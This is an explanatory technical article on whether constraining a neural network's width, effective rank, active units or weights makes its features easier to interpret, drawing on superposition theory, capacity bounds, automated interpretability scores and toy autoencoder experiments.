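# Does limiting a neural network's dimensions make it easier to interpret?

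## Ways to count and limit a network's dimensions

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to weights set by training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and they hold what the network has computed about its input so far. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own list of hundreds or thousands of activations at every layer. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations. They acquire meanings as a by-product of training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

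Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, after a network has been trained, what its internal numbers stand for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". One proposal for making this easier is to give the network fewer numbers to work with, either by adding a penalty to the training objective or by building a limit into the architecture. Whether the remaining numbers will be easier to explain depends a good deal on what counts as a dimension.

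### Units, features and directions

A *unit* is one position in a list of activations, and a researcher can watch its value on its own while the input changes. A list of n activations is also a point in n-dimensional space, where each unit is an axis. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve in this part of the image".

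In the most convenient case, each feature has its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. This seems to be rare in large language models, so researchers usually allow a feature to be any *direction* in the space, whether or not it lines up with an axis. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present to degree xᵢ, the whole activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … over the features present. The standard example is from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The embeddings have a gender direction, which need not line up with any single coordinate.

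Whether it even makes sense to read units one at a time depends on the layer. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could scramble a word embedding with any invertible linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically while all its coordinates have changed. The axes there are an accident. A layer that applies a nonlinear function to each number separately is different, because the function acts along the axes and so gives training some reason to line features up with them. (It doesn't guarantee that they line up.)

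Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions of "feature" without settling on one. While writing, they had in mind properties that a sufficiently large network would each give a dedicated neuron, which suggests that extra neurons make features easier to see. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are stricter and count a structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the associated behaviour. They add that a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

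### Five counts that a penalty can lower

*Width* is the number of units in a layer, which the designer fixes before training. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model of the same name, trained on children's stories. The model passes 256 numbers per token from layer to layer, but each of its five layers contains a much wider stage of 32 × 256 = 8,192 units.

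*Effective rank* measures how many directions the activations use, however many units there are. Write the activations for many inputs as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The singular values of this table, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, strongest first. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a direction that the network barely uses counts as much as the main one. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives shares that add up to one; take the entropy of the shares; take the exponential of the entropy:

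pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Two singular values of 9 and 1 have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy of about 0.325 and an effective rank of about 1.38, although the ordinary rank is 2. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli wanted a real-valued measure because gradient-based methods need small changes to have small effects, so they cannot minimise a whole number. Effective rank can therefore also be used as a training penalty. In *Learning Compact Representations via Intrinsic Dimension Regularization*, Patel, Bukkapatnam and Batra penalise a network when its effective rank strays from a target range. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced the effective rank from 39.7 to 12.6 and accuracy from 96.6% to 96.5%.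 A network may well have more dimensions than it needs, but accuracy does not show whether the compact version is any easier to explain.

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) puts eigenvalues instead of singular values into the formula for effective rank. If these are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, they correspond to the squares of the singular values, and the effective rank in the example above drops from 1.38 to about 1.07. Effective rank also differs from *intrinsic dimension*, the number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the data, although the title of Patel and colleagues' paper suggests otherwise. *IdEst* (2026) illustrates the difference with a helix, which extends in three directions even though a single number locates any point on it.

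*Active count*, often written L0, is the number of units that are nonzero on one input. The most direct way to limit it is a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The Sparse Transformer keeps 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer at each token. Those 8 change from token to token, so nearly all the units get used over a whole corpus.

Limiting the number of dimensions active per token can require more dimensions in total. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different combinations of width and active count (K) and fitted a formula for prediction error. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times wider to keep the error the same.

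*Features used per decision* is the number of features that matter for one particular output, and it can be much smaller than the number present. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer assigns probability 0.98 to "eat". The prompt is about ten tokens long, and up to 40 units are active at each token, 8 in each of five layers. Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 units were enough to reproduce nearly all of that probability. A set of units like this, together with the connections between them, is called a *circuit*. The researchers found this circuit by searching for it after training, which had not directly penalised its size.

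*Nonzero weights* are the connections that remain when training forces most of the weights to zero. A layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million possible connections. Removing 99% of them reduces the number of other units one has to look at to see where a given unit gets its value. It doesn't change the width, and it doesn't necessarily change the number of units active on an input. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training and feature-sparse training as separate methods.

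### Four features in four dimensions and in two

A small example shows how these counts can differ. Suppose exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and a layer has to store which one. With four units, the obvious code is one-hot, in which A is (1,0,0,0), B is (0,1,0,0), and so on. With two units, the layer can store A as (1,0), B as (−1,0), C as (0,1) and D as (0,−1). This code loses no information, because each feature still has its own point. Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn such opposite pairs in training. A third code rotates the two-dimensional one by 45 degrees, so that A becomes roughly (0.7, 0.7), B (−0.7, −0.7), C (−0.7, 0.7) and D (0.7, −0.7).

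| | One-hot, four units | Opposite pairs, two units | Opposite pairs, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Active units per input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Features needed to decide "is A present?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonzero weights that write the code | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Features that each unit responds to | 1 | 2 | 4 |

(If one subtracts the average activation first, as many analyses do, the one-hot code has effective rank 3, because the four values always sum to one. The other two columns stay as they are.)

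Going from four units to two halves the width and the effective rank and leaves the other three counts unchanged, but it doubles the number of features per unit, which matters most to someone reading the units. The rotation doubles that number again without changing the width or the effective rank. Roy and Vetterli prove that a rotation never changes effective rank, so a penalty on effective rank does not favor the middle code over the one on the right. A penalty on active count or nonzero weights does. This can matter a lot in a wide layer, where 8,192 units with an effective rank of 12 could each be a different blend of the same dozen directions. There would still be 8,192 units to read, and none would be simple.

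A unit that responds to one property is *monosemantic*, and a unit that responds to several unrelated ones is *polysemantic*. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a polysemantic unit's activation affects behaviour tied to each of those properties. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. The two-unit codes above do this with four features in two dimensions. They work because the features never appear together. If A and B appeared together, their vectors would cancel to (0,0) and the layer would hold no trace of either. The mathematics of sharing dimensions is largely about how rare such collisions have to be.

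*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity and superposition are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Researchers observe polysemantic units, and superposition is one explanation for them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest alternative in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are stored along perpendicular axes and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each feature and the directions don't overlap. A unit may also compute something that people don't think of as one thing. For example, a network can multiply x by y using x + y and x − y, and a researcher who varies x and y separately will find units that seem to respond to both for no good reason.

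The difference matters when considering a penalty because rotation and superposition call for different remedies. Rotation can be fixed by aligning features with units, and the layer may have more dimensions than it needs. Superposition occurs when a layer has too few dimensions for its features, so removing more should make the problem worse.

People disagree about whether limiting a network's dimensions makes it easier to interpret. A reader with a fixed amount of time gets further with 50 numbers than with 5,000, and a network with fewer dimensions may drop features it didn't much need. But it may instead keep those features and pack them more tightly, so that each number represents more of them. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately produced tight packing by training an ordinary dense layer to imitate the wide, sparse layer in their model. Each unit of the dense layer mixed about 150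 of the original units. Whether a network drops features or packs them presumably depends on the kind of limit and on the data.

### Three standards for an explanation

"Easier to interpret" also needs pinning down, since researchers use at least three standards that are easy to run together.

The least demanding is that a person or a language model can *describe* the unit: shown the inputs on which it is most active, they can say in a phrase what those have in common. A stricter standard is that the description *predicts* the unit's activity on inputs that played no part in writing it. The strictest is that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs. (Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels, from "some decoder can detect the feature" up to an account that predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.)

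A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label was plausible, but new sentences about belts did not activate the feature. *FADE* also distinguishes how well a description fits a unit's strong activations from *purity*, the degree to which strong activations occur only for the described concept. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of units that scored best on a common prediction test had slightly worse purity than the average unit.

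The gap between predicting when a unit is active and explaining how the network uses it is wider still. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 study in which one language model described the units of another, gives the example of a unit that is active on full stops. This description predicts the unit's behaviour perfectly but leaves open whether the network uses the unit to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. A unit's effect can also be easy to describe even when its inputs are hard to describe. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a feature that made the model produce words to do with reputation when they activated it, but the inputs that set it off had no simple description.

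Testing faithfulness requires changing something inside the network and measuring the effect. For the circuit in the hungry-Jack example, Korznikov and colleagues set every unit outside the circuit to zero and divided the remaining probability of "eat" by the original probability. The circuit's 11 units scored 0.95, where 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the prediction. Zeroing only the circuit left 0.2 of the original probability, so the rest of the network could still contribute a little to the prediction. Puri and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a different calculation, the largest increase in concept-related text that they can produce by turning a unit up or down, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

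### How an automated interpretability score works

People can check a few hundred units by hand, and models have far more than that. Most of the studies that compare large numbers of units therefore let a language model do the describing and the checking. In outline, the 2023 OpenAI procedure, with details from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), runs like this:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the unit's activation at every token.
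2. Pick five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the unit is most active. Set negative activations to zero and rescale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Show the excerpts and the numbers to a language model (GPT-4 in the original) and ask for a short description of what activates the unit.
4. Give a language model the description alone, together with new excerpts, and have it guess the activation at every token.
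5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the guessed and the real activations. That is the score: 1 for guesses that rise and fall exactly with the real values, about 0 for guesses no better than chance.

The choice of excerpts in step 4 matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a common mix of five excerpts with high activation and five random ones. OpenAI applied its procedure to all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

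Guessing a number for every token is expensive, and many later studies use an easier test. In *detection* scoring, the judging model reads the description and some unseen texts and says which of them activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues argue that this does more than save money, because the units they studied are inactive on more than 99.99% of texts, so most of what there is to predict is whether a unit is active. Korznikov and colleagues use ten active and ten inactive texts per unit and report the share of correct answers, averaged over 100 units. SAEBench, a standard test suite for the units of sparse autoencoders (wide dictionaries that researchers fit to a trained model's activations), is similar. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), its judge writes a description from 15 short passages with the active tokens highlighted and is then tested on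 14 others without highlights. Chance is 0.5 on a balanced detection test and 0 on the correlation test, so a score of 0.6 is much closer to chance on the detection test. Even within one kind of test, scores from different studies may not be comparable, since van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that choices such as the text corpus moved scores more than the design of the dictionary did.

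All of these tests measure prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also tested OpenAI's descriptions causally, by intervening on the units, and even the descriptions given the highest confidence did badly.

The scores also don't directly measure monosemanticity. Suppose a unit is active equally often on texts about dice and texts about poetry, and a detection test uses ten active and ten silent texts. The description "dice" gets five of the active texts and all ten silent ones right, for a score of 0.75. The description "dice or poetry" gets a perfect score. A mixture lowers the score only when no short description covers it, so two features per unit may not lower the score at all, while 150 would rule out a good one. The opposite pairs in the four-feature example raise another problem. Because step 2 sets negative activations to zero, the describing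 model would be given A and never B, and Puri and colleagues note that tests based on activations also mostly ignore the negative side. The unit could therefore pass for monosemantic even though its description leaves out half of what it stores.

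## What theory predicts when dimensions are scarce

The opposite pairs in the four-feature example work because the four features never occur together. Real features sometimes do, and the damage depends on how crowded the layer is and on how the next layer reads it. Most of the theory starts from the picture of features as directions that Elhage and colleagues used. A layer with m dimensions stores d features as

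h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where h is the activation vector, f lists how strongly each feature is present on one input, and W has one column per feature, its direction wᵢ. Under superposition, d is larger than m.

### Interference

The simplest way to read feature i back is linear: pick a readout direction vᵢ and take its dot product with h. This gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

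The first term is what one wants. The sum is *interference*, the amount that other features add to the reading of this one.

Overlapping directions do not always interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction less than 90 degrees apart. A linear readout can still recover both features perfectly if each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. But this only works when there are at least as many dimensions as features.

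Shi and colleagues show that when a network represents d uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, in fewer than d dimensions, every linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least d − m, where m is the number of dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, the error is at least 3 however the features are arranged. Dropping three features and storing the other two perfectly also gives an error of 3, so superposition can do better only if the network has a nonlinearity.

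### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one unit stores two features. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p and absent (value 0) otherwise. The unit stores them as h = f₁ − f₂, so h is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are.

The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is Var(f₁) / (Var(f₁) + Var(f₂)) = 1/2, whatever p is. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the variance to be explained shrinks as fast as the interference does. (Unequal weights only move the error around. With h = f₁ − af₂ the explained shares are 1/(1 + a²) and a²/(1 + a²), which always add up to one.)

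A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, does much better. ReLU(h) reads the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads the second. Both are right unless the two features occur together, in which case h is 0 and the layer looks empty. That happens with probability p², so the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. Giving the unit to one feature and dropping the other explains 50% on average, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3. (Shi and colleagues put the break-even point at 1/2, because in their comparison the readout guesses 0 for the dropped feature instead of its average.)

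This could make linear probes misleading. Researchers often fit these linear readouts to test whether a layer holds some property, but a probe could explain only half the variance of a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove a similar result for many features. They study a network that compresses its input to m dimensions and then rebuilds it, and they measure how much lower its error is than the error from always guessing zero. With a linear readout, or with directions that don't overlap, the improvement is at most of order p × m. It can reach order p × m³ if the readout cubes its result, there are more than m³ features, and p is below about 1/m³. Ignoring constant factors, ten dimensions would then give an improvement of about 1,000p instead of 10p.

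### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure crowding with a quantity that they call a feature's *capacity*:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Overlap with other directions increases the denominator and so lowers the capacity.

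Three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have dot products of −1/2 with each other, so each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from two others and 144 degrees from the other two. The squared dot products are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 0.4. In both cases the capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

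Capacities can never add up to more than m. One way to see this is to consider uncorrelated features of equal variance, for which Scherlis and colleagues also show that Cᵢ is the share of a feature's variance explained by reading along the feature's own direction. Linear readouts leave at least d − m of these shares unexplained in total, so the capacities sum to at most m.

When three features are arranged at 120 degrees, each has a capacity of 2/3, but a ReLU readout can still recover a feature exactly if it is the only one present and feature values are never negative. The interference on the other two is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. If all three are present with equal values, their directions cancel, and no readout can distinguish the result from an empty input.

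Scherlis and colleagues prove that when the capacities add up to m, the directions must fall into groups, with each group spread evenly through a subspace perpendicular to the others. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The first three features have a capacity of 2/3 each and the other two have 1/2 each, which adds up to the three dimensions available. Small groups are easier to interpret because one can choose axes on which each unit mixes only a few features, whereas in one large group every unit mixes many.

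### When sharing a dimension pays

Scherlis and colleagues also work out when a network should share dimensions at all. Their model network has to compute v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance, but it has fewer squaring units than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

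Here κ is the average of x⁴, the fourth moment. With the variance fixed at 1, it is also the kurtosis, which equals 3 for a normal distribution and is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, including a weight of zero, and the second is the loss from interference. As κ grows, neglecting a feature adds more to the loss relative to interference.

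If κ is 3 or less, the best solution gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. If κ is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies in the range

2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ

The network gives each feature above this range its own dimension and drops features below it. The threshold λ is the value at which the capacities add up to m, so it rises as dimensions become scarcer.

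Sparse features have a high κ. If a feature is present with probability p, and its values are then spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 once p is below 0.6. With p = 0.36, κ is 5, and the formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives these capacities for four features with importance 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Dimensions | Importance 4 | Importance 3 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
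|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, if κ ≤ 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With three dimensions, each feature the network keeps has its own dimension. With two, the second and third features share a dimension. With one, the third feature is dropped and the top two share the dimension that remains. So a narrower layer may drop some features and pack others together at the same time, and only the bottom row matches the hope that a network with few dimensions will simply drop the features it doesn't need. The exact thresholds are specific to this quadratic model, though the role of sparsity agrees with the ReLU example above.

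### How wide a layer has to be

The results so far concern average error, which can be low even when a layer fails on rare inputs. Garg and colleagues instead require one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, for every possible combination of up to k features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log d is enough and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.

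The k² factor comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. If k features are present and each contributes up to μ, the total can reach kμ, so μ has to be about ε/k to keep the error within ε. The number of dimensions needed to fit d random directions with overlaps below μ is proportional to (log d)/μ², and so to k² log d when ε is fixed. The proof that one cannot do much better starts with a narrower layer, where some readout must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing those k features puts the reading off by more than ε.

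The number of dimensions a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its width. It needs many more dimensions when many of those features are present at once.

A readout that uses *sparse optimisation* needs fewer dimensions than a linear one. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, it picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. This recovers every combination of k features exactly with a width of order k log(d/k), provided that the feature directions are suitable (random ones usually are, but the three at 120 degrees are not). For a million features, leaving out constants, going from 10 present features to 100 multiplies the width required by the linear readout by 100 and the width required by sparse optimisation by about 8.

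A network's next layer applies a linear map, adds a bias and then applies a simple nonlinearity such as a ReLU, rather than running an optimisation. Garg and colleagues prove that the bias and ReLU reduce the width needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU does well because the average gives little weight to the input on which both features are present, but such inputs determine the worst case.

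The worst case may also be too pessimistic. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random and the set of present features is fixed in advance, a linear readout succeeds with high probability at a width of order k log d. With 10 features present out of a million, no noise, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the constants in the two proofs imply that about 1,500 dimensions are enough for one fixed set, compared with about 26,000 for all sets at once. However, trained directions need not be random. Vompa notes that features like "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps when they occur together but could interfere with "Christmas in July".

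There is also a tradeoff between a dictionary's total size and its active count, the number of entries it uses at a time. Suppose a dictionary of directions describes every activation using at most k entries at a time, and the data are varied enough to include all the combinations. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a dictionary with even one fewer entry that still describes every activation perfectly must use at least 2k entries on some input. In the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their trained models, a lower active count also requires a wider layer.

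### Why a rank penalty does not line features up with units

A layer can have room for all its features and still be hard to read, because the features lie at an angle to the units. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe proofs that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear transformation. That leaves open which mixtures of features end up on which units. (The proofs assume as many dimensions as features.)

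A penalty on rank cannot favor one rotation of the activations over another. Rotating a table of activations H means multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix Q, and HQ has the same singular values as H. Effective rank, rank itself and the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values, a common penalty for reducing rank) depend only on those values, so rotation changes none of them. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, which keeps the outputs the same too. A nonlinear function on each unit may still favor a particular rotation.

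An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations, depends on the axes. In the four-feature example, it totals 4 over the four inputs when the opposite pairs lie along the axes and 5.66 when they are rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation leaves the nuclear norm at 2.83 and the sum of squares at 4. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) likewise notes that rotating a network's weights leaves a penalty on their squares unchanged but generally changes an L1 penalty, unless the rotation only reorders the coordinates.

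Statisticians have long faced this problem in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Any rotation of the factors fits the data equally well, and in the 1930s Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that makes them sparse. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows why this can work. Sparse factors have high kurtosis, which is enough for Varimax, a standard rotation method, to find the right rotation. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, high kurtosis also makes sharing dimensions worthwhile, so the features that benefit most from sharing are also the ones whose directions can be detected statistically.

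L1 fails when the data have no special directions. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers inputs spread evenly around a circle and a layer of ReLU units tuned to different angles. Rotating all the tunings together leaves the average L1 total unchanged. With only a few evenly spaced inputs, however, some rotations give a lower average total than others.

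Penalties other than L1 can also depend on the axes. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) combines a penalty on squared activity with a requirement that activity be nonnegative, and fixes the size of the readout weights. A unit that mixes two factors then needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity nonnegative when both factors are at their lowest, and squaring makes the penalty for one high baseline larger than for two low ones. The paper proves that each unit carries at most one factor in every solution that minimizes the penalty.

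That result needs at least as many units as factors. When features outnumber units, no rotation can give each feature its own unit, so a penalty that depends on the axes can reduce the mixing but not remove it. (A similar freedom makes the individual directions of low-rank adapters, small add-on updates used in fine-tuning, ambiguous whenever there is more than one.)

### Predictions for the five counts

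The predicted effect of narrowing a layer depends on how many features are worth keeping. If the layer has more units than it needs for them, it can lose the extra units without forcing features to share units. Once it has too few, narrowing it further makes it drop the least important features if they are dense, and makes more features share units if they are sparse. Most properties of text are absent from most texts, so features in language models are mostly sparse, and theory predicts that narrower models will have more features per unit.

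Penalising effective rank looks worse than narrowing the layer. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the rank of W, so once the spare directions are gone, removing more crowds the features together just as narrowing does. But unlike narrowing, the penalty keeps all the units, and it does nothing to align them with features.

A limit on **active count** has the best theoretical support, provided that features line up with units and the layer is wide enough to give every feature a unit. The k in the width bounds is the number of features present in an input, which the data determines. The designer can only limit the number of active units, and the two numbers match only if features line up with units. In a crowded layer, three features may well make every unit nonzero. Limiting active units pushes features towards this alignment because the limit depends on the axes. But if width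 stays fixed while the active count falls, the layer has to lose information or mix features.

The theory predicts little about **features used per decision**, because it covers how a network stores and reads features, not what it does with them. Interference does suggest that crowding should make short explanations less accurate, even when the decision itself is simple. If a readout overlaps slightly with every other feature present, an output that depends mainly on three features also depends a little on many others, so an explanation that names only the three will be somewhat unfaithful.

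A limit on **nonzero weights**, like a limit on active count, depends on the axes. A unit with four incoming connections can combine at most four units of the previous layer, which helps interpretation if those units are monosemantic. But features can still share units when there are few connections. In the four-feature example, the one-hot code and the opposite pairs both need four nonzero weights, so the network would also need enough width to end up with the one-hot code.

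These predictions assume that the linear model holds, that features are sparse and that each feature is a single direction. The linear model fails for some simple scenes. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must store more than the sum. Klindt and colleagues also have to assume that a mixture of features is harder to interpret than a single feature. That seems reasonable, but the "dice or poetry" unit shows that an automated score may not reflect the difference.

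The argument for packing holds only if features are sparse. When features are dense, κ is low, and a network in the model of Scherlis and colleagues represents its most important features separately and drops the others. A penalty on width could then work as hoped, but the network would lose whatever the dropped features were doing.

The assumption that each feature is a single direction is doubtful for features that belong together. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish unrelated features that share dimensions to save space from related features whose arrangement carries meaning. For example, a model may place the days of the week in a ring. The ring may need only two dimensions, even though seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a capacity of 2/7 each, which looks like severe crowding. Splitting the ring into seven separate units would hide the fact that Monday comes between Sunday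 and Tuesday.

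## Small networks whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to check whether a narrow layer has dropped features or packed them together. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on synthetic data. They choose the features, how often each one occurs, and how much it matters, then use the trained network's weights to work out how it represents each feature, if at all.

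### Which features get a dimension

Elhage and colleagues did this with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Each input is a list x of n feature values. A feature is absent (0) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

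Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave feature i. The length of column i of W is close to 1 if the trained network represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't. The column's dot products with the other columns show whether the feature shares its dimension.

A network with two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance stored more features as sparsity (S) increased. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At S = 0.8 it stored the top four as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At S = 0.9 it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU always kept the most important features, one per dimension. In a run with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only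 when sparsity was high.

The bias b helps features share dimensions. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias also removes small positive interference. However, the negative bias makes the output for the present feature slightly too low.

To map where each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1. They varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the probability p that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01, with ten networks at each setting. The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or the difference x₁ − x₂. The expected losses are easy to calculate:

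- only the first: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- only the second: p/3 − p²/4
- the difference: (1 + I)p²/6

A dropped feature costs its variance times its importance, because the best the network can do is output the feature's average. The difference code makes no error unless both features are present, in which case both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. Choosing the lowest loss gives this phase diagram:

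| Probability that a feature is present | Network drops the second feature | The two share | Network drops the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | I below 1 | never | I above 1 |
| 0.5 | I below 0.67 | I from 0.67 to 1.5 | I above 1.5 |
| 0.3 | I below 0.24 | I from 0.24 to 4.2 | I above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | I below 0.06 | I from 0.06 to 17.5 | I above 17.5 |

Two equally important features share a dimension whenever p is below about 0.57. This threshold is higher than the 1/3 for features that are either on or off, because sharing still preserves some of the larger value when both features are present. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, with sharp borders. At a border, the best solution changes abruptly from one code to another, so a slight change in how often a feature occurs can determine whether it has a dimension to itself.

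Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 equally important features. They found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network stores, as long as there are many more features than dimensions. This qualifies the prediction that narrowing a layer crowds its features. Narrowing packs features more tightly only while the layer has room for more. Once the layer is as full as the sparsity of the data allows, narrowing it makes the network drop features, and the remaining ones share dimensions to the same extent as before.

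Crowding depends on weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, as well as on width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes similar networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. Changing the weight decay changed how many features the networks represented at a given width, and the frequent features were more likely to get a direction.

These autoencoders show whether features share dimensions, but they can't show whether individual hidden units are interpretable, because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so its axes are arbitrary.

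### More units for the same features

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied a layer whose units can be read individually. A fixed random matrix mixes 512 features into 64 numbers, which the network feeds to a layer of k ReLU units. The network has to output the original 512 values. Each feature is present on one input in 64, so about eight are present at a time. The researchers could change k without changing anything else about the problem.

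They scored each unit by presenting the features one at a time and dividing the unit's largest response by the sum of its responses to all of them. A unit that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted any unit scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

The loss was a poor guide to how readable a network was. With 1,024 units, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps in training) reached the same loss, but some were mostly monosemantic and others mostly polysemantic. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the last four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. So training doesn't necessarily produce a readable network, even when a readable one would have the same loss.

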